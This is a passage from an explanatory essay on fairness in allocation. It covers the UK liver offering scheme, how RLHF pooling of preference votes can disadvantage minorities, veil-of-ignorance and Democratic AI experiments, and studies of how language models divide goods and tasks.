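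The five-year limit is a proxy for lifetime benefit. The patient groups say the designers chose it because they lacked longer-term data, and that it underestimates the benefit to younger people. Now that more data exist, the groups want the scheme to give more weight to later years. This would require predicting survival over decades from records of older operations and treatments. As the example shows, a slightly longer limit might also change little.

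Errors in the model are a separate problem. Records of survival without a transplant are incomplete, because they stop when a patient receives one. If doctors before 2018 had been quicker to give livers to very sick young people than to equally sick older ones, the young people left on the list would have been unusually healthy, and a model based on them would overestimate how long young people survive without a transplant. The Edinburgh group warns that biases in waiting-list data may have made the scores less accurate. But older patients' higher predicted risk was probably at least partly real, since giving them more livers brought the death rates of different age groups closer together.

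Patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, a type of liver cancer, also had problems with the scheme. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a paper for its liver advisers, records concern about how many livers the scheme was offering them. The patient groups cite the *Lancet* letter on this point and describe the problem as an unintended consequence. NHS Blood and Transplant adjusted the algorithm, but in April 2025 the groups were still asking whether the change had worked.

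The original models dated from 2014. When NHS Blood and Transplant tried to update them, it got "unexpected results", so it changed the registration year the models used as their baseline. The new estimates took effect in October 2022. Seven months later, the organisation removed whether a patient was in hospital from the score, although this had been a statistically significant predictor. In September 2019, an untested software change had affected which patients appeared on the list for an offer, and it took eight days to remove.

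The evidence doesn't show how much each cause contributes to the longer waits. Researchers could test the limit's effect by using the same model to recalculate past scores over ten or twenty years. They could look for errors in the model by comparing its predictions with what happened to younger patients who stayed on the list.

### Giving the sickest priority

Many countries rank patients by urgency. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* cites Australia as a country that has traditionally relied on MELD, a score that predicts how long a patient will survive on the waiting list. In the two-patient example, a sickest-first rule would still favor the 65-year-old, who has only a year to live without a transplant.

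Its effect on younger people in general depends on how officials measure sickness. In the Edinburgh data, the younger and older groups had the same median MELD score (16) and the same median UKELD score, so ranking by either measure would put the typical younger patient level with the typical older one. But if officials ranked patients by the British model's predictions of survival without a transplant, the older group would keep nearly all of its advantage, because those predictions are based partly on age.

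A sickest-first rule can also waste livers. *Liver transplantation in elderly patients* warns that, unless doctors set a limit on how ill a recipient can be, some livers will go to patients too ill to survive long after the operation. Some people who badly need a transplant have low MELD scores, including patients with cancer or repeated bile duct infections, so countries that use MELD often give these patients extra priority. In the British replay, ranking by need alone did worse overall than ranking by benefit.

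### Giving priority to those who have lived fewest years

According to the "fair innings" argument, named after a turn at batting in cricket, everyone should have the chance of a reasonably long life. On this view, someone who would die at 33 has a stronger claim than someone who would die at 66. In the two-patient example, the 30-year-old would rank first under both a fair-innings rule and a lifetime total.

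The two rules can disagree if the younger patient would gain less. Suppose a transplant would let a 30-year-old live to 36 instead of 31, and a 65-year-old live to 76 instead of 66.

| Who gets the liver | Younger patient dies at | Older patient dies at | Total years lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patient | 36 | 66 | 102 |
| Older patient | 31 | 76 | 107 |

The total favours the older patient, who would gain ten years, while the younger would gain five. Maximin, applied to length of life, favours the younger patient. The sum of logarithms also favours the younger patient, but narrowly (7.773 to 7.765), so a prioritarian with less aversion to inequality could choose the older one.

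A rule that always chose the youngest patient would give the liver to a 30-year-old who would gain only a few weeks of life, even if a 31-year-old could live for decades with it. A more moderate rule would multiply each patient's expected gain by a weight that falls with age. Officials would then have to choose and defend those weights openly, whereas the present score favours older patients without any stated policy to do so.

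### A review of the scheme

In 2025 a committee reviewed the scheme and proposed substantial changes. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the September draft report, the committee recommended, among other things, a score based on need that would draw on more than UKELD and could include quality of life. It also recommended that the scheme stop using age as an unadjusted variable, that patients be able to appeal against their priority, and that a public calculator let them see how the scheme arrived at their score.

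PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease typically diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties. It backs these proposals but wants extra points for groups that would otherwise lose out. It also worries about delays, because some earlier changes to the scheme had gone unimplemented for more than five years after officials agreed to them.

The review was complete by December 2025. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, named Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the critical *Lancet* letter, as joint leader of the work to put it into practice. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, a 2026 paper, still describes the Transplant Benefit Score as the method in use.

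In the meantime, PSC Support wants centres to keep choosing who gets the livers that the score does not cover. Doctors have shortened the wait for some PSC Support members this way, though these livers carry a higher risk of failure.

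## Language models trained on average ratings

A company that trains one language model for millions of people needs a single way of answering each question, even where those people want different things. Developers usually ask people which of two answers they prefer and pool the replies. Training on the pooled replies can leave a minority worse off without raising average welfare.

### One reward for everyone

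The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, describe in three steps. Developers first train a model on good examples of the task. They then show people pairs of its answers to the same prompt, and fit a score for every answer, called the reward, to the choices people make. The usual formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is

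probability of choosing answer 1 over answer 2 = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. A gap of 1 between them corresponds to a 73% chance of choosing the better answer, and a gap of 2 to 88%. Finally, developers tune the model to earn higher rewards, minus a penalty for moving away from the version they started with.

Fitting one reward to everyone's choices treats disagreement between people as if one person were choosing inconsistently. Suppose an answer is worth +1 to 60% of users and −5 to the other 40%, and the alternative is worth 0 to everyone. If all raters pick what they prefer, the answer wins 60% of its comparisons and gets a reward 0.41 higher than the alternative, but its average value is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4.

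Even with this modest lead, tuning can make the model give the majority's answer almost every time. If the model starts out giving the two answers equally often, a penalty weight of 1 makes it give the majority's answer 60% of the time. Lowering the weight to 0.1 raises that to 98%.

Policy X in the first section hurt the worst-off person but raised the total. In the voting example, the minority is worse off and the total is lower, so a utilitarian and a supporter of maximin would both choose the alternative. The votes don't show this because they record which answer each person prefers but not how strongly.

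### What pooled votes measure

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that if raters compare all pairs of answers equally often, the fitted reward ranks the answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by the share of comparisons it wins. The paper's hypothetical example is a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most users gain slightly, while poorer students lose information they need to afford college.

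The Borda count can also work against a majority. Suppose 60% of users rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, but A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, because everyone prefers B to C. B therefore gets the highest reward, even if the 60% care a great deal about getting A.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling ranks answers by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same reasonably regular distribution for every answer. An answer about the Pell Grant breaks this condition because it matters enormously to a few users and very little to the rest.

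Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from choices like these, no matter how many it has. Numerical ratings would help, since a score fitted to them by ordinary regression approaches the true average, which is −1.4 in the voting example. But a rater could then gain influence by writing −50 instead of −5. They warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

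### How far the average can fall

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average utility these methods can lose. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average the method delivers, in the worst possible population. They assume that utilities run from 0 to 1 and that the number of comparisons is unlimited.

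They also assume that people choose somewhat randomly, and more so when two answers are close in value. How consistently people choose an answer therefore partly reflects how strongly they prefer it. In the voting example, if opponents almost never chose the harmful answer, it would win only if its mild supporters chose it more than about 83% of the time.

The number β measures how decisive people are. The lowest distortion that any method can guarantee is

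(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

Without the penalty for moving away from the original model, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this.

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

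At a distortion of 2.53, users get about 40% of the average utility they could have had. The lower limit applies to every method if each rater makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers. If raters make several comparisons, it still applies to RLHF and many other voting rules.

The proof uses a small minority with strong preferences and a large majority with weak ones. For example, let β be 5. Suppose 9% of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while 91% value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.04. The minority nearly always chooses the special answer, and the majority chooses against it only 55% of the time. Every answer then wins about half its comparisons, so one cannot tell from the votes which answer is special. But the special answer has an average value of 0.09, compared with less than 0.04 for each of the others.

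RLHF can do far worse when there is a limit on how much tuning may change the model, because its distortion can then grow exponentially with β. When people disagree, a single reward function can't fit every comparison, so it fits the pairs that raters saw most often. If the tuned model must choose between answers that raters seldom compared, the reward function may rank them in the wrong order.

Nash learning from human feedback, a proposed alternative, finds a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in a vote, rather than fitting a reward. Gölz and colleagues prove that it achieves the lowest possible distortion whatever the limit on tuning. But it still relies on votes, so with fully decisive raters it would also select the harmful answer in the voting example.

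### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a single reward model serves a group worse the more distinctive the group's preferences are and the fewer raters it has. Their alternative applies maximin to groups. A program sorts raters into groups by assigning each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, then refits the models and repeats both steps. It then tunes the language model in small steps, each of which raises the reward of the group that is worst off at that point.

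They used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups and varied the groups' relative sizes. The table shows how often a single reward predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1, the reward predicted the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss would. Average accuracy, weighted by group size, would still be about 69%, the same as with equal groups, so a developer who checked only the average would not see the problem.

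The researchers then tuned Tulu2-7B, a small open model, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the original model's. Under a single reward and a 10-to-1 majority, the tuned model won 45% to 46% of comparisons judged by the minority's preferences. With maximin it won 56% to 60%. Its win rate by the majority's preferences also rose, by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points, but differences that small mean little with only 50 test prompts.

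Protecting the minority may have done little harm to the majority because the groups' wishes were compatible. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, and a review can be both. In the voting example, however, every member of the majority would lose 1 unit under maximin.

Maximin also requires comparing rewards between groups. Choices reveal only the differences between rewards, so the zero point of each group's scale is arbitrary. Moving it can change which group counts as worst off.

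Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a protection that doesn't require sorting people into groups. Their method estimates a range of scores for each answer and ranks answers by a score near the bottom of that range. They used data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, a model trained the ordinary way gave the harmful answer the higher score 25% of the time. Ranking by the low score reduced that to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

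### Putting a floor under each person's welfare

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of combining people's preferences on four datasets of real choices. The choices were about who should receive a kidney, where a charity should send donated food, whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and which of two language model answers is better. The language model dataset covers 2,387 raters.

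The researchers estimated how much weight each participant gives to features of the options, such as the years of life a patient would gain. They then described each decision-making model by how much more of each feature it delivers than a coin toss between the options. A person's welfare is the sum of these amounts, using that person's weights. The researchers can then easily compute the model with the highest total welfare, with or without guarantees for individuals.

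RLHF provably affects everyone's welfare as if the model answered each question by picking a rater at random and following that rater's choice. This matches the voting example with a penalty weight of 1. If raters are fully decisive and count equally, theorists call the result a random dictatorship. The table shows how much of the highest possible total welfare it loses, with a coin toss counting as zero.

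| Choices about | Approximate average split between raters | Loss of total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 83–17 | 15.7% |
| Language model answers | 80–20 | 26.0% |
| Donated food | 76–24 | 31.0% |
| Unavoidable crashes | 70–30 | 41.8% |

Random dictatorship lost more welfare the more evenly people were split, but nobody can gain under it by misreporting their preferences. When choices are noisy, people can gain under RLHF by exaggerating how strongly they feel.

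Some of the 2,387 raters were worse off than with a coin toss under each of the three methods: RLHF, random dictatorship, and the model with the highest total welfare. The gap between the best-off and worst-off raters widened as choices became more decisive. Random dictatorship had a lower total, but at high decisiveness it spread welfare the most evenly of the three in all four datasets.

Wojtowicz and colleagues then maximized total welfare on the condition that nobody fell below a chosen floor. This is equivalent to giving more weight to the welfare of people who would otherwise fall below it. Average welfare dropped as the floor rose, though the researchers only plot the drop and don't state its size. Most of the drop came from protecting a few people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's.

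The choice of floor can matter as much as the decision to have one. The table applies four rules to the voting example.

| Rule | Each of the 60% | Each of the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the majority's answer | +1 | −5 | −1.4 |
| Follow a random rater | +0.6 | −3 | −0.84 |
| Nobody worse off than with a coin toss | +0.5 | −2.5 | −0.7 |
| Highest total | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any departure from an even split would leave one group worse off than a coin toss would, so the floor permits only the coin toss. The floor therefore protects the majority's small gain and leaves the minority with a large loss. A real model answers many questions, and people can make up on one question what they lose on another, so a floor would usually be less restrictive.

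These results depend on how the researchers measured welfare. They inferred how much people care from how consistently they choose, so someone who chooses less consistently counts for less in the total. The fitted preferences predicted 88% of new choices about kidneys but only 60% of those about crashes. In three of the datasets, "welfare" is the participants' satisfaction with a rule for treating other people. The kidney total excludes the patients' own welfare.

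### Choosing whose preferences to collect

Developers can also protect people earlier, when deciding whose opinions to collect. Human labels are expensive, so some developers have an AI system predict what each person would prefer. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines which predictions to replace with real answers when the budget covers replacing only 20% of them.

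They score each persona (a user described by a written profile) by how accurately the training labels represent that persona's preferences. They then apply Atkinson's formula to the scores, optionally giving extra weight to a target group. At each step, their program acquires the label expected to raise the result most. The table gives the scores for one collection of synthetic personas, from Africa, with a random tenth of them as the target group.

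| How the 20% were chosen | Average | Lowest-scoring tenth | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| For the highest average | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| Double weight for the target group, γ = 6 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Across the four main collections, the last rule raised the target group's score by 3.7 to 4.1 points compared with the highest-average rule. The average fell by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, but the score of the lowest-scoring tenth also fell in three of the four collections.

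Inequality aversion alone raised the score of the lowest tenth by less than 0.3 points. One reason is that aiming for the highest average already sends labels to the people whose preferences the AI predicts worst. In the African collection, aiming for the highest average raised the score of the lowest tenth by 10.5 points and the average by 8.5. In Kenya, by contrast, the poorest households were mostly not the ones that gained most. Another reason is that Ding and colleagues add 0.5 to every score, which originally ranges from 0 to 1, before applying the formula, so even at γ = 6, a persona at the level of the lowest tenth starts with only about 25% more weight than an average one.

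Inequality aversion had a larger effect when the target group had double weight. Without it, the double weight devoted more than a third of the labels to a tenth of the personas and lowered the average by roughly 0.5 to 0.8 points. Adding inequality aversion recovered most of that loss.

Ding and colleagues then trained language models on the labels. With double weight and γ = 6, labeling 20% of the comparisons produced 75% to 86% of the average improvement that labeling all of them would have. But in the two collections where they varied the priorities, doing so changed each final score by at most 0.13 points. Using their method instead of random selection changed scores by at least 0.37 points. The scores measure how well a model predicts preferences, so they don't show how much anyone would gain from its answers.

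### Giving people different answers

The model that Ding and colleagues trained reads each persona's profile, so it can give different people different answers. In the voting example, the 60% would get the answer they like and the 40% would get the alternative, for an average of +0.6. Nobody would lose or envy the other group's answer.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method for overlapping groups, such as women and people over a certain age. For every group at once, the method matches the best distortion that Gölz and colleagues found possible for a whole population. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, and the limit on tuning permits that answer, the group's distortion approaches 1, the value at which there is no loss.

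One test of the new method used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. Nash learning, which served everyone the same mix of coffees, had a distortion of 1.28 for the worst-served group, compared with 1.12 for choosing coffees at random and 1.08 for the new method. Nash learning raised average welfare above random choice but lowered welfare for several groups, as policy X did. Serving the groups differently gave every group a better result than either Nash learning or random choice.

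This works only if the system knows something relevant about the user. Brodkey and colleagues prove that personal data unrelated to preferences can't improve the worst-case guarantee. The college chatbot would need to know or guess which students have low incomes, and some may not want to disclose that. Developers would also need about ten times as many comparisons in total to get equally precise results for a group that makes up 1% of users as for one that makes up 10%.

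Personalizing answers doesn't help when one decision affects everyone. A hospital can't rank the same patients for a kidney by a different rule for each person it consults, and a car can't both swerve and stay in its lane. A model dividing money among several people can't give each of them the split they prefer.

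## What people and language models choose when they divide

Researchers have studied which rule people choose for an AI making decisions that affect everyone, which rule an AI learns when it is trained to win people's votes, and how language models divide things when they make the choice themselves.

### Choosing a rule before knowing your place

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues recruited 2,508 people in Britain for five online studies and analysed responses from the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant belonged to a group of four who harvested trees on separate fields, some dense and some sparse, and expected a bonus for every tree. An AI assistant would harvest extra trees for part of the group. The participant could tell it to "collect as many trees as possible", which sent it to the dense fields, or to collect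 trees for the most disadvantaged players. Weidinger and colleagues call the second option prioritarian, but it is closer to maximin because its aim is to raise the lowest harvest.

Some participants knew their field when they chose. The rest chose before learning their field, behind what the philosopher John Rawls called a veil of ignorance. Rawls expected people behind the veil to protect the worst-off, while the economist John Harsanyi expected them to maximize the total.

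The table shows how much the veil raised the odds of choosing to help the worst-off. An odds ratio of 2.6, for example, would raise the share who choose to help them from 50% to 72%.

| Study | People analysed | Version of the task | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | Written description | 9.3 |
| 2 | 776 | The same, with more people | 2.6 |
| 3 | 707 | Live video game | 2.2 |
| 4 | 213 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 |
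| 5 | 196 | Options labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

Most people behind the veil told the assistant to help the worst-off. The size of the veil's effect is less certain, since the 95% confidence interval in the first study runs from 2.7 to 37.6. In the fifth study, participants saw bar charts of the harvests but no description of the principles. Weidinger and colleagues think people need such a description to start reasoning morally. The phrase "most disadvantaged" may also have made one option sound kinder. But the fifth study was small and could have missed a moderate effect.

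When participants explained their choices afterwards, those behind the veil mentioned fairness more often in every study except the fourth, where the difference was not significant. One wrote that, without knowing their field, "I might as well make it more fair for everyone". In the first study, mentions of fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, attitudes to risk for 6.5%, and political views for at most 2.5%.

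Weidinger and colleagues conclude that fairness drives these choices more than caution does. But the comparison favours fairness, because people who have just helped the worst-off are likely to call their choice fair, whereas attitudes to risk were measured with a general questionnaire. The fourth study also complicates the conclusion, because the veil made participants more likely to help the worst-off position even though they knew that no other human could benefit. They may have been protecting themselves in case they were given a sparse field, or following a habit of fairness.

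### Whether the choice survives

After the harvest, the researchers gave each participant a new random field and asked which instructions they would choose for another round. The table covers people in the second study whose first choice had helped them but no longer would.

| First choice | Repeated it after choosing behind the veil | Repeated it after choosing with a known position |
|---|---|---|
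| Help the worst-off | 66% | 30% |
| Maximize the total | 29% | 33% |

Only the choice to help the worst-off was more stable when people had made it behind the veil of ignorance. Most people who had maximized the total abandoned that principle once it stopped benefiting them. The 30% figure is unsurprising, because those participants had known from the start that they would benefit from helping the worst-off, and many had probably chosen it for that reason.

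The veil also made choices more stable in the first and third studies, but had no significant effect on stability in the last two. The extra round was hypothetical, so nobody lost money by sticking to a principle.

### A rule trained to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI to find a rule that most people would vote for. In each round of their four-player game, one player received 10 coins and the other three received the same smaller amount, such as 2 each, though in some groups all four received 10. Players could keep their coins or put them into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a "referee" shared it out.

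The AI's rule competed with three simple ones. The first divides the fund equally. The second pays players in proportion to the coins they contributed, and the third in proportion to the fraction of their own coins they contributed. If one player has 10 coins, the others have 2 each, and everybody contributes everything, the round ends like this:

| Rule | Player with 10 coins | Each player with 2 coins | Total |
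|---|---|---|---|
| No fund | 10 | 2 | 16 |
| Payment by coins contributed | 16 | 3.2 | 25.6 |
| Equal shares, or payment by fraction contributed | 6.4 | 6.4 | 25.6 |

Payment by coins is a Pareto improvement over having no fund. When everyone contributes everything, the other two rules each leave the rich player 3.6 coins worse off, and their payouts differ only when someone holds back. If the rich player contributes 5 coins and the others contribute everything, equal shares give each player 4.4 coins from the fund, while payment by fraction gives the rich player 2.5 and the others 5 each.

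Each rule affects what people contribute. Under equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, so a player earns more by letting others contribute. Contributions fell over the rounds. Under payment by fraction, poorer players learned to contribute more, but the rich player did not. In the example, the rich player would earn the most by contributing nothing.

Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how people had played in earlier games, because training the AI on live players would have taken too long. The AI used reinforcement learning to find a rule that won as many of these simulated players' votes as possible. The simulated players voted according to their payout divided by their starting coins, which was the best predictor of real votes. An extra coin therefore did about five times as much to win over an undecided player who started with 2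 coins as one who started with 10. This worked like a welfare weight in favour of the poor, although it came from what wins votes rather than from a moral judgement.

The AI's rule paid players roughly according to the fraction of their own coins they contributed, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half. A player who contributed 4 of 10 coins would get almost nothing back, even though that is more than a player with 2 coins could contribute. Koster and colleagues describe the rule as helping players who started with less at the expense of those who started with more.

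### How people voted

New groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted for the one they wanted to play under again. The study's preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), breaks down the votes by how many coins players started with.

| Rival rule | Votes for the AI's rule, all groups | Votes for the AI's rule, groups with 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins |
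|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% | 56.8% |
| Payment by coins contributed | 60.8% | 62.2% |
| Payment by fraction contributed | 54.5% | 43.5% |
| Rule trained on purely self-interested simulated players | 57.2% | 55.4% |

(The breakdown for payment by fraction adds up to 53.8%, below the published 54.5%.) In the most unequal groups, the AI's rule got fewer votes than payment by fraction. The two rules showed no reliable difference in votes when the two most unequal kinds of group were combined.

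The AI's rule also won more votes than human referees did. Koster and colleagues trained 61 former players as referees for up to an hour and paid them £2 for every vote they won. In groups with 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins, 62.4% of players preferred the AI's rule. The referees were less willing than the AI to give the rich player a low payout, and they gave poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had.

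### Why a majority differs from a total

Each coin contributed adds 0.6 coins to the group's total, however the referee shares out the fund. Someone who wanted to maximize total coins would therefore care only about how much people contribute. But in all four comparisons in the table, a player's own payout relative to their starting coins predicted their vote, while the group's total contributions did not. In a survey after the vote, the best predictor of a player's vote was which referee they thought would leave them better off.

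A majority can therefore choose an option with a lower total, as in the previous section's voting example, or neglect the worst-off. In the first section's example, policy X would beat the starting position by two votes to one, even though the third person would fall from 3 to 1.

In Koster and colleagues' unequal groups, the poorer players were always the majority, so self-interested voting favoured redistribution. The researchers chose these groups to resemble real income distributions, and acknowledge that in other settings their method could produce a "tyranny of the majority". They suggest adding protection for minorities to the AI's objective.

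The rich player did have one form of protection, which was to refuse to contribute. When starting coins were unequal, the rule trained on self-interested simulated players gave nearly everything to the poorer three. Real rich players soon stopped contributing, which left the whole group with fewer coins, and most people voted against the rule. Simulated top earners in the AI Economist also cut back in a way that hurt the poor. Withholding protects only people who have something the majority wants, so it doesn't help a patient waiting for a liver, who has nothing comparable to hold back.

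### Later work by the same group

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews two later methods. The first starts with a random rule, so researchers don't need to supply rival rules. People vote between two runs of the rule, which differ by chance, so their votes contain some information about what they like. The researchers train simulated voters on the results, use these simulated voters to improve the rule, and repeat the process with new people. After about seven cycles, the rule was more popular than strong human-designed alternatives.

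Players change their behaviour whenever the rule changes. The second method accounts for this by letting simulated players adapt quickly to each version of the rule, while the rule changes slowly over many batches of players. The resulting rule encouraged contributions in simulation and also worked with real people.

Neither method solves the problem of minorities. Tacchetti and colleagues also warn that people might change their behaviour to influence a rule if they know it will be trained on what they do. They add that voting alone leaves out deliberation and political institutions.

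### How language models divide goods

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) gave four language models ten small problems that people had answered in a 2007 experiment. Each problem gives the values that a few people place on several objects, and some problems also include money to divide. The researchers asked each model 100 times for the fairest division.

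One problem has three objects and 5 units of money. The first person values the objects at 45, 30 and 25, the second at 35, 40 and 25, and the third at 50, 5 and 45. Three of the possible divisions lead to these amounts of welfare:

| Division | First person | Second person | Third person | Total | Chosen by people | Chosen by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 45 | 45 | 45 | 135 | 55.1% | 8% |
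| Envy-free | 45 | 40 | 50 | 135 | 12.7% | 0% |
| Highest total | 5 | 40 | 95 | 140 | 5.2% | 16% |

In the equal division, each person gets one object and the second person gets all the money. The third person still envies the first, whose object the third values at 50. Giving the money to the third person removes the envy but leaves the second with less than the others. The division with the highest total gives the third person two objects and the first person none. The table shows the version in which the first person gets all the money to compensate, but the percentages cover every way of splitting the money.

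The next table shows how often the answers to all ten problems met each standard. One answer can meet several.

| | Highest total | Envy-free | Maximin | Smallest gap in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4% | 43.8% | 34.4% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 40.9% | 33.3% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.0% | 51.1% | 24.1% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16.8% | 38.6% | 14.4% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 36.2% | 25.8% | 13.6% | 6.5% |

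People often chose the most equal division even when it met no other standard, and the models hardly ever did. This is the largest difference between them, and it appears in the last column. Most problems have several envy-free divisions and few equal ones. One has 28 envy-free divisions and one perfectly equal division. The table therefore doesn't show that people care more about avoiding envy than about equality.

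The models may have failed to find the equal divisions rather than rejected them. Their explanations show that they often gave out objects one at a time to people who valued them highly, a method that seldom leads to equality. When Hosseini and Khanna gave the models a short list of divisions for each of five problems, GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in every problem, and Claude did so more than 70% of the time in all but one. Gemini and Llama still almost never chose it, and Gemini usually picked the division with the highest total value.

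### How wording changes the division

When Hosseini and Khanna asked for the "most desirable" division, or just for "an allocation", instead of the fairest division, all four models moved towards the highest total. Telling a model that it cared about equality had little effect. GPT-4o did best with that instruction, but it found a perfectly equal division only about 17% of the time.

Changes unrelated to fairness also affected how the models divided the objects. When the researchers required answers in a fixed format, the most common division changed in three of the ten problems for GPT-4o and in seven for Claude. With that format, Gemini chose one division 99 times out of 100 in one problem, but only 7 times after the researchers listed the objects in a different order.

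### Language models handing out work

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models assign questions to 12 smaller models of unequal ability. They treated each question as a job opportunity, so a smaller model's welfare was the number of questions it received. Their score, much like one of the AI Economist's objectives, is the product of equality and return. Equality measures how evenly the questions were divided, and return measures correct answers relative to the cost of producing them. The table compares the highest- and lowest-scoring language models with three simple rules.

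| Who gets the next question | Equality | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever has had fewest | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| One of the best performers so far | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3's choice | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| A random recipient | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5's choice | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian preference. All 20 spread work less equally than chance would, but none achieved 60% of the return from favouring the best performers. Grok 4 did worse than the fewest-first rule on both measures. Much of the inequality therefore brought little benefit, and poor judgement may explain it just as well as a preference for the total. GPT-5 and some other models relied heavily on the recipients' initial ratings instead of their results. The models were also shown only the three most recent turns, while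 the simple rules used running totals.

Instructions also changed these choices. When DeepSeek-V3 had to explain each decision in one sentence, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its return rose. Threatening penalties for inequality or promising rewards for equality raised the average equality score of ten models by 0.08 and lowered their return. Appeals to fairness as a value had a much weaker effect.

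No people did this task, so it can't show whether people would have shared the work more equally than the models did. Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may choose differently.

### From small games to policy

Researchers can isolate a cause in a game, but rarely in records of a real policy. Weidinger and colleagues randomly chose which players knew their position, and Koster and colleagues had the same people play under two rules. These experiments are good evidence that knowing their position changes which rule people prefer, and that rich players contribute less when they get little back.

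These choices are weaker evidence about how much a society should redistribute. A choice between two options only sets a limit on how much weight someone puts on the worst-off. Suppose the assistant could collect either 10 trees for the best-off player or 6 for the worst-off. Someone who chooses the 6 values a tree for the worst-off player at least 1.67 times as much as one for the best-off, but might choose the 10 if the 6 fell to 5. To estimate a person's inequality aversion, researchers would have to vary how many trees are lost by helping the worst-off player. They would also need to offer mixed rules, such as a guaranteed minimum combined with a high total, which people favoured in some earlier experiments.

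The players' wealth also differed from real wealth. A computer handed out the fields and coins at random, so nobody had earned a better position. People may be less willing to redistribute income they think others worked for. The stakes were also small: the maximum harvesting bonus was £1.50 in Weidinger and colleagues' studies, and total pay was up to £8 in Koster and colleagues' main experiments. A rich player could stop contributing but could not move to another group, as a company or wealthy taxpayer sometimes can.

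Koster and colleagues say their results do not support letting an AI make policy without human intervention. An organization that wants a language model to divide real money or work would need to test it with the exact instructions, format and order of names it plans to use. If the organization knows which rule it wants, an ordinary program can apply that rule the same way every time.

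## Arguments for the sum, for the worse off and for envy-freeness

The experiments in the previous section show which rules people choose. Economists and philosophers have also argued about which rule is right, and the main rules they propose can lead to very different divisions of a sum of money, even between two people.

Suppose two people have 100 units of money to share. One has a disability and gets half as much welfare as the other from any amount. The disabled person's welfare is ½√x with x units, and the other person's is √y with y units, so each extra unit adds less welfare than the one before.

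| Rule | Money for the disabled person | Money for the other person | Disabled person's welfare | Other person's welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 20 | 80 | 2.2 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Prioritarian (γ = 1) | 50 | 50 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 10.6 |
| Envy-free | 50 | 50 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 10.6 |
| Maximin | 80 | 20 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 8.9 |

### Harsanyi's impartial observer

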